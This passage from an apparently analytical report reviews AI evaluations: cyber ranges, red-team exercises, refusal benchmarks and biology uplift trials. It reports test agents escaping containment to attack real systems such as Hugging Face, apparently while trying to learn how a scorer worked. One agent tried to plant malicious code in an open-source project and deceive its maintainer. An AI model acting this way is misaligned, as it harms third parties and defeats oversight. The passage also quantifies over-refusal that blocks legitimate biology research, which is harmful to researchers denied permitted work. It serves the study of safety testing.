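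The espionage campaign came to light about half a year before any model completed The Last Ones, which suggests that range results can lag behind real misuse. This can happen because a range usually requires the agent to do everything, whereas a human criminal can step in when the model gets stuck. Booz Allen describes current intrusions as largely autonomous, with people intervening only at critical points. A model that fails near the end of a range could therefore already be useful to a skilled attacker, and a developer who adds safeguards only after a model completes a range on its own may add them too late.

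The Hugging Face intrusion raises a similar doubt about hardened ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model from that July, later failed every run of Zero Energy. If the agents in the intrusion had roughly the same ability, a model's failure on a hardened range is poor evidence that ordinary companies are safe from it.

These comparisons cannot validate the tests precisely. Reports of an "AI-assisted" attack often omit which model the attackers used, which steps it performed and whether the attackers would have succeeded without it. Victims may never learn that AI was involved, and failed attacks go unreported. To check whether a score predicts danger, researchers would need incident reports that recorded the model, the amount of human help and the state of the target's defences. They could then check whether attacks became more frequent or more successful after models passed a given range.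 No such series of reports currently exists, and the several days of disrupted services at the British department cannot be linked to a particular test score.

There is less evidence about defence than about attack. The contest in the table was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the finalists' systems found 77% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43 of the 54 they found. The attack tests show a broadly similar rate of improvement. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and the contest provides little evidence about whether companies apply repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

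Defenders have access to such models. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists large banks and security companies among the participants, and UK AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. Neither example includes a figure for attacks prevented, so a rising score on attack tests cannot show whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more.

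### When agents under test attack real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco) reports that an agent also accessed four other public services during the same test. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the incident and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

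Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The company stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

UK AISI found its own incident on July 28. It had been comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving changes, who refused the code. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

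Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents used material that earlier agents had left behind.

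The test design partly explains this behaviour. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. However, some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

It is unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and UK AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that believed it was in a simulation would have made a different kind of error from one that knowingly deceived a stranger, but the stranger faced the same danger either way. The tests can therefore create an unintended hazard, even when the testers are trusted and the model is not available to the public.

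UK AISI contained the activity within an hour of discovering it, but it had begun on July 25. The agency discovered it through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. UK AISI then stopped all related tests, disabled internal access to its most capable models, told the people affected and began to audit past evaluations. It also said it would work with METR on an independent review.

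The problem occurred at more than one laboratory. On the day UK AISI published its findings, OpenAI said that Irregular had found another case (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### New rules for containing tests

UK AISI announced three changes after the incident. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It is also designing evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

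The last of these checks improves both measurement and safety. If a task has no permitted solution, an agent's failure is misleading, and the task may also push the agent towards a forbidden solution.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They apply when agents undermine the operator's rules or human oversight without being told to. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, testers would watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before agents resume work, and notify the government.

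These steps address problems that the summer's incidents exposed. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and UK AISI's agents acted for up to three days before anyone noticed. But even good incident response only limits the damage after an agent has acted. Network controls can prevent the action, so they are more important when a single intrusion could cause serious harm. The steps are also voluntary, so their effect depends on whether developers adopt them.

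Testers can go further and simulate everything the agent might reach, including people. In September 2026, UK AISI published such a test of GPT-6 Astra, built around the kind of attack that its agents had attempted in July. With the cyber filters off, Astra carried out unrequested attacks on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had been flagged fewer times for serious misbehaviour than Sol. A model can behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse on a difficult attack task, so testers need to examine both.

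### What testers lose without the internet

UK AISI originally allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Attackers can download tools, read documentation, look up newly published flaws and contact people who might help them or be deceived. An agent without internet access has only its training and what the testers provide, so it may fail only because it lacks a file that an attacker could find in seconds.

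The lack of internet access matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. The Astra models solved Zero Energy even though UK AISI ran it with the internet off, which if anything makes the result more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because the model might have done better with outside resources.

Testers can avoid some of the loss by copying useful tools and documentation into the range, or by permitting connections to a short list of approved sites. They can also simulate colleagues and customers, as in the September test. But they have to guess in advance what an agent might use, and an inventive agent may look for something they did not include. Copied websites also go out of date, which matters when an attack depends on a recently disclosed flaw.

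An artificial internet may also be easier to recognise as a test. In an experiment that UK AISI reported in April 2026, an agent in a sealed test environment identified the agency by name, despite countermeasures, and reconstructed some of its research activities. Making a test safer could therefore make its results less representative.

Older and newer results also become harder to compare. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests until July 2026, but Zero Energy was offline. A trend line that crosses this change may understate progress, since later models worked with fewer resources. Rerunning an older model under the new conditions would take some computing and a few days of testing, and would show how much of the difference comes from internet access.

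## Expert red-team exercises on capabilities and safeguards

Software can check whether an attack in a cyber range has reached its goal, but judging a model's advice on growing a virus takes laboratory experience. Developers rely on expert red-team exercises for such judgements and to test whether a model's safeguards hold.

### How an exercise runs

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. They found little agreement on what red-teaming involves, and listed questions that organisers should answer before, during and after an exercise.

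Organisers first decide which version of the model to test, which misuse to look for, and how much risk they would accept. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Drawing on that work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the harm and working back to the ways someone might cause it, which they consider more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack techniques. They also suggest that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of CBRN weapons may not need testing for that hazard, though a developer would have to review that exemption as small models improve.

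Next the organisers recruit the team. Feffer and colleagues found that the teams in the six exercises were made up of handpicked experts, crowds of volunteers or paid workers, or language models set to attack other models. Experts who test for CBRN hazards may need government security clearance because some of the details are secret. The choice of experts affects the findings, since people tend to look hardest at the risks they know. Virologists may miss a problem with explosives, and university scientists may give little thought to how a criminal would buy supplies.

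The team then needs access to a version of the model without safeguards if it is testing capability, or with all of them if it is testing the safeguards. Most expert teams in the six exercises used the developer's ordinary programming interface, and only some received a version without safeguards. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to say whether the team's time, tools and computing power match those of the attacker it represents.

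The briefing sets whether the team looks for many kinds of failure or examines one in depth. Vague instructions and short deadlines work badly together. In some of the exercises, participants kept returning to topics where they could easily get a harmful answer and left harder ones untested. This is a serious weakness in testing for CBRN hazards, where the harder topics matter most.

Grading is probably the least reliable step in red-team exercises. Steph Guerra of RAND, who took part in such exercises a few years ago on a small federal team, recalls that the models' answers to questions about biological attacks were creative, useful, fluent and very confident. Graders have to ignore the fluency and confidence, because a wrong protocol can have both. It helps to score accuracy separately from completeness, and to check whether a short search would have turned up the same advice.

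At the end of an exercise, the team reports what it found and the developer decides what to fix. At Microsoft, for example, the red team identifies risks and the product teams deal with them. Public reports vary in how much they disclose. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. Organisers usually disclosed costs when they had hired crowdworkers but not when they had used experts. It is reasonable to withhold the dangerous answers, but publishing how many experts took part and how long they worked would give an attacker little help.

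### Finding a failure or measuring how often it happens

In free exploration, experts follow up whatever looks promising. One confirmed dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, even if the team needed a thousand attempts. Exploration can also reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people have already defined. Once a red team has identified a new kind of harm, others can write a benchmark for it.

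Exploratory red-teaming cannot show how common a failure is. If a team reports six dangerous answers, a reader needs to know how many requests the team made and how it chose them. Experts also learn as they go, so their later requests succeed more often, and the overall success rate depends on when they stop.

To estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, testers have to fix the requests and the number of attempts in advance. If they make 300 requests and get six dangerous answers, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. This estimate applies only to requests like the ones they wrote, so it is of little use if an attacker would ask something quite different.

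A structured comparison adds a second group or a second version of the model. It can show whether a new filter reduced the number of dangerous answers, or whether people plan better with a model than without one. But everyone must follow the same procedure, so experts are less free to pursue hunches. It therefore makes sense to explore first, then measure the most worrying failures under fixed conditions.

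### The RAND planning exercise

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers and write plans for a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

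According to the certification company AI CERTs, plans written with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than plans written with the internet alone (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 64% of the time. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

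By a standard approximation, a difference of −0.22 with a p-value of 0.64 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 points worse to 0.7 points better. Amazon's rule counts an improvement as material if it is at least 10% of the scale's range, which would be 0.8 points on this nine-point scale. The exercise therefore made a large benefit unlikely but did not rule out one almost big enough to count under that rule.

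Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to differences between participants. One unusually good planner can change a small team's score by more than access to a model does. They suggest that later studies use more researchers and more models, and remove other sources of variation.

Critics also pointed out that the models still had their safeguards, so a low score could reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge. The result was therefore more relevant to models that companies host than to open-weight models. The highest score went to a separate team chosen for its skill in getting past refusals, which is slight evidence that refusals lowered the other teams' scores. But that was a single team, and it may simply have planned well.

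The exercise also ended with a written plan, so it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory. Later trials with novices tested that more directly. The models used are now three years old, so the result is useful today mainly as an example of method, not as evidence that current models are safe.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This more worrying conclusion does not directly contradict the earlier result, because Mouton and colleagues asked whether teams did better with a model than with the internet, while the examples concern what a model can explain.

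### Would another team find the same thing?

If a red team reports that a model seems safe, a developer should want to know whether a second team would agree, but there is little direct evidence on this. To get it, an organiser would have to give two independent expert teams the same model, instructions and time, and then publish how far their findings overlapped. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues describe provides such a comparison, and separate reports are hard to compare without reporting standards.

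The limited indirect evidence suggests that agreement may be poor. Mouton and colleagues saw individual differences as a drawback even when teams had the same task and scoring scale. Irregular and UK AISI got conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra on hardened networks, but they used different tests, so their results don't settle the question.

A second team would be worth the money for another reason. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many failures both teams missed:

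estimated total = (failures found by team A × failures found by team B) ÷ failures found by both

Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures and the other finds 15. If 12 are the same, the estimated total is 25, of which the teams have together found 23, and this suggests that the search is nearly complete. If only 3 are the same, the estimate rises to 100, of which they have found 32, and this suggests that most of the failures remain undiscovered.

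The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, some failures are much easier to find, so both teams will find those and the formula will underestimate the total. A large overlap between the teams' findings is therefore only weak reassurance that they have found most of the failures, though a small overlap is still a clear warning that they have not.

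### Pressure from inside the company

A capable team can still produce a misleading result if its employer does not want bad news. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI, or worked closely with testers, in areas such as e-commerce, fashion and social media.

Eleven described testing that began only after the software was complete, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. One tester said that his boss had hinted on the fifth day that the defending team should win. Another's team found it could interfere with a weather prediction system, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the defenders.

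Some companies tested only what a regulator might check. One interviewee worked from a government list of several thousand sensitive words and tried to make the model repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably go after the worst. If the law requires red-teaming but sets no standard for its quality, companies could respond this way.

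Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Friendly relations could also cause problems, because testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws where the developers already expected them.

None of the 17 interviewees listed CBRN testing as their field, and more than half had less than a year's experience. We cannot tell from the interviews how often such pressure affects hazard tests at the largest AI companies. Those companies employ more experienced testers, but a finding that delays an important model costs them far more, so they may have a stronger incentive to avoid such findings. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development. Outside testers can also help, provided the company does not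 choose them for their leniency or control what they may report.

### How to express the strength of a safeguard

Testers can report the share of harmful requests that a model answers. This share is easy to measure and compare, but it usually reflects what happens when someone asks once and gives up. A persistent attacker will try again, so testers also need to know how much skilled effort it takes to get a dangerous answer.

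They can measure that effort in expert hours. Suppose a team works for 400 hours without success. If successes would otherwise arrive at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is:

P(no success) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

Four hundred hours of red-teaming without a success rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one success every 134 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding within 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Reporting that no one succeeded in 400 hours is a stronger claim than reporting no successes without the hours, but it is still compatible with a safeguard that an expert could defeat in a month.

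The number of hours is also hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing, since ten tired contractors may achieve less in 400 hours than one specialist in 40. Once a weakness has been shared, the next attacker may need no expertise. A developer should therefore report who the testers were, when they first succeeded, and whether one success led to answers on many topics. Organisers of expert exercises rarely disclose the resources they used, so outsiders usually cannot compare two safeguards in this way.

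A further difficulty is working out which safeguard did the job. A request may pass through the provider's own filter, the model's trained refusals and an extra filter that a customer has added. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the provider's part from the rest:

blocked or changed = P + (1 − P) × D

If a model's provider has already refused a request, a later filter cannot add anything. Mahato tested six combinations of models and added filters, and two, both using Claude Opus, passed his rule for telling riskier requests from benign ones. Anthropic, the provider, had alone intervened on the riskier requests 55.3 percentage points more often than on the benign ones. The added filters narrowed that gap by 4.3 points in one combination and left it unchanged in the other. A tester who looked only at the final result could have credited the filters with interventions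 that Anthropic had made.

It is also hard to tell whether a partly censored answer is safe. Mahato tried using language models to judge what information remained after a filter edited an answer, and none met the standard he had set in advance. Software can detect an outright refusal much more easily than it can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### What refusal benchmarks show

A refusal benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of requests a model refuses. It does not replace a red team, which searches for new ways past the safeguards, but anyone can run it on many models to compare them.

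SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them when the user is an ordinary member of the public, and should answer the other 144. Those 398 include 149 dual-use research questions that a model could reasonably answer for a verified scientist. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models, so general claims about AI safeguards will not hold for every model.

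*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower area, protein design. It has 47 tasks, each written for three kinds of target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under the tightest controls. It also includes 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. Of the 19 models tested, seven refused all 15 in every trial and three refused almost none.

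The table compares the benchmarks for some of the models they share. BioTIER's developers retested three of these models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test.

| Model | RefusalBench: openly harmful requests refused | BioTIER: risky prompts refused | BioTIER: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 95.5% | 78.7% |
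| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 80.2%, then 68.0% | About 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 67.2%, then 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% (preview version) | 45.5%, then 73.5% | About 98% or more |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | Below 30% | About 98% or more |

These models look almost equally safe in the first column but not in the second. RefusalBench's 15 requests are deliberately clear-cut, whereas BioTIER's prompts vary in directness and in how much expertise they assume. Testing only obvious requests doesn't show a developer whether the model refuses less obvious ones.

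Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the main RefusalBench prompts, the highest share of any model, although a third of those prompts concerned harmless human proteins. On BioTIER, it refused fewer than 30% of the risky prompts. Both results could be correct, since the questions and testing conditions differed. But a buyer who saw only one of them would consider the model either extremely cautious or permissive, depending on the benchmark.

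Marshall and colleagues used the same prompts and grading in May and July, yet the scores of three of the four models they retested changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.8's score stayed the same. Gemini's refusals had shifted almost entirely to a filter outside the model, so Google had apparently changed the service around it. Any published safeguard score therefore applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test, and a developer needs to repeat the test after every change.

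A model can also refuse most risky prompts overall and still fail on one topic. Four Claude models refused more than 94% of BioTIER's risky prompts, but a single topic, which the researchers have not named, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. An attacker interested in it would get almost no refusals, even from models with excellent overall scores.

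Measured refusal rates also depend on the scoring rules and on the wording of the models' standing instructions. BioTIER counts a response with warnings as an answer if it contains what the user asked for. Weidener and colleagues put partial answers in a separate category and found an overall refusal rate of 30.2%, or 47.3% if partial answers are counted as refusals. Half of the 18 leading models they tested often hedged but still helped with the most sensitive targets. When they tried four alternative wordings of the instructions on five models, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

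### Refusing the right requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a list of dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore use a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of sensitive requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing, and a perfect score is 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions' because it refused more benign requests without becoming better at refusing sensitive ones.

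But J's reliability depends on how the requests are labelled. RefusalBench's most sensitive tasks describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which is how a treatment might work. A model that helps with this loses points, though many scientists would want it to help. On RefusalBench, J therefore measures how strongly a model reacts to the names of dangerous agents more than whether it recognises harmful intent. BioTIER's labels are better suited to judging safeguards, because several specialists had to agree that the public should not receive the answer.

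Even on BioTIER, the most cautious models refused more of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of them, while most models refused under 2%. BioTIER deliberately includes harmless prompts on topics close to dangerous ones, and the refusals clustered there, so the rate for everyday biology is probably lower. Gemini's results suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. It refused far more of the risky prompts in July than in May, while its results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points.

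False refusals can far outnumber correct ones because dangerous requests are rare. If one in 1,000 questions in these borderline areas comes from someone who should not get an answer, then at Sonnet's rates the model would refuse nearly 250 legitimate questions for every dangerous one. That may be acceptable to prevent a pandemic, but only if the refusals stop the attacker.

### What over-blocking costs researchers

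Mahato sent models a set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A laboratory cannot recover the missing answers by adding its own filter afterwards, because the provider has already blocked them. It can only rephrase the question, apply for special access or change provider.

A refusal may delay a person with a single question by a few minutes, but it can stop the whole job when a model is running a series of research tools by itself. If a model refused each of five steps with a probability of 33%, independently, it would finish only about 14% of jobs (0.67<sup>5</sup>). Real refusals are not independent, since a model that accepts the first step of a project may well accept the rest, but the problem does occur. Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied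 Scientific Intelligence, cite a protein-design benchmark on which three of six leading models refused every task, and say they have met such refusals in their own work.

None of these studies measured how many projects researchers delayed or abandoned. The burden also varies by field. A cancer laboratory may never notice the safeguards, while a group developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus may run into them every day. If the vaccine group switches to a permissive model, the strict provider loses a customer without making the world safer.

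BioTIER's three categories suggest a compromise in which a provider would refuse the most dangerous questions from nearly everyone, answer dual-use questions for verified scientists, and answer harmless ones for anybody. Guerra also prefers managed access to outright bans and notes that researchers already use a similar system for human genome data. The provider would have to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, which may be hard when the user is an independent researcher or works at a small university abroad. A stolen account would also defeat the system, so a test of the safeguards has to include the checks on users.

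### Safeguards on open-weight models

A strict provider's refusals also have limited effect if other models will answer. The most permissive model in the BioTIER study alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. BioTIER does not check whether the answers were correct or detailed enough to use, so these figures show the limits of refusal, not how much real help is available. The best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the risky prompts, about half the rate of the strictest closed models.

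A good refusal score may mean little for an open-weight model, because Guerra's team at RAND found that the safeguards are cheap to remove. She thinks "many capable actors" could obtain a capable model and remove its safeguards. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but she says it is unclear whether they will ever succeed. She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either, though their developers can watch for misuse and fix weaknesses.

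Some recent open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. The non-profit SaferAI gave cyber-attack and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed.

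Testers should measure what open-weight models can do with their safeguards removed, because results from the unmodified version can mislead regulators and others who rely on them. Few developers seem to have adapted their tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating these models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

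## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Uplift trials test whether people do better at a task with a model's help, whereas red teams and refusal benchmarks test what the model will tell them. These trials take months, so there are few, and three published in 2026 supply most of the evidence. Two of the three were published in the same month and used models of the same generation, but their results seem to conflict. In one, novices who had a model's help did far better on biology tasks at a computer, while in the other they were no more likely to complete a long laboratory procedure.

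### Designing a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on computer-based tasks. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had novices write attack plans.

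| | Laboratory trial | Computer tasks | Attack plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Someone with at most two weeks' practice in the main methods | Someone who reports little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Someone with a little college science but no completed major or minor in the field (no minimum for nuclear plans) |
| What the control group may use | Websites, videos and read-only forums | Internet search without AI features | An ordinary search engine |
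| What the researchers score | Physical samples | Answers and finished computer work | Written plans |
| Who grades | Staff who do not know the group | Mostly fixed answer keys | Experts who do not know the group |

Someone who counts as a novice in one trial might not in another. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, and most were undergraduates. Zhang and colleagues gave their written questions to people from fields such as English and philosophy. A report that novices gained nothing and a report that they gained a lot may therefore describe different kinds of people.

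The control group has to work without AI, which is getting harder to arrange because search engines now offer AI summaries. Active Site blocked AI tools, email and messaging apps on its participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid AI but could only track use of their own platform. If control participants secretly use a model, the trial will underestimate uplift.

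Researchers should also choose their main measure and statistical test before they see the results. If a model had no effect and the researchers tried 20 independent measures, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared statistically significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Active Site publicly registered its main measure in advance. It relaxed the success criterion for one laboratory task after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

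Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try, but graders can be kept from knowing. At Active Site, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before staff measured them. Amazon's facilitators checked each plan for phrases that would have revealed that the participant had used a model, such as a remark about the model's answers.

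### The small trials before 2026

Gupta and colleagues summarise earlier human studies, including one that OpenAI ran in 2024. In that study, 50 experts and 50 students worked on written biological tasks, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with only the internet. OpenAI found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results are limited evidence about how much current models help people.

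Anthropic's trials were smaller. One with 30 experts in 2024 found no significant benefit, and a laboratory trial with eight people in 2025 found no evidence of uplift. In another 2025 trial, with eight to ten people in each group, participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Opus result was about half Anthropic's fivefold threshold, but Zhang and colleagues report that it contributed to the decision to apply stricter safeguards.

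*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. Over about three days, the participants had to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the model group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for two in the internet group and three in the model group.

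Even the most impressive-looking result, the one for first attempts, could easily be due to chance. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise about 26% of the time. With five people per group, a difference is significant in a two-sided 5% test only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

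The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. In an earlier version, volunteers used a model with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version with o1 did not have this problem, but participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe how people use models and where they fail, rather than depend on significance tests, because people and tasks vary too much.

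They are right that a single pass rate leaves out most of what can be learned from a trial. But a developer with a threshold has to make a yes-or-no decision, and detailed observations of ten people cannot show whether a model doubles the success rate. Their advice on choosing tasks is easier to accept. A task should be hard enough that few people in the control group finish it, and researchers should divide it into parts that participants can attempt separately, so that those who fail early can continue. The pilot's task was too easy, and the one Active Site later used was too hard.

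### Active Site's laboratory trial

The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the developers' safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

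The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was success at the middle three, which together resemble how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but provided no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

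Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Models seemed to help most with growing cells. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, one-sided). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison deserves less weight because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, and because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance created by random assignment. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

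Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that access to AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

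They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so the 22 comparisons are not independent and provide little more evidence than four would. They still suggest that the models helped people start the tasks and make progress, even if few finished.

### What the null result rules out

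A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For a comparison of two success rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

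If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a two-sided test would need n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066<sup>2</sup>, or about 320 people per group, to detect the difference reliably. Active Site had groups of 77 and 76, which would have given that test only about a 28% chance of detecting the doubling. Active Site actually planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and needs about 250 people per group.

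The trial's designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and 75 people per group were enough to detect a difference that large. Outside experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At a base rate of 20%, a trial with about 80 people per group could detect a doubling. An easier task would therefore have improved the trial's ability to detect an effect as much as quadrupling the number of participants.

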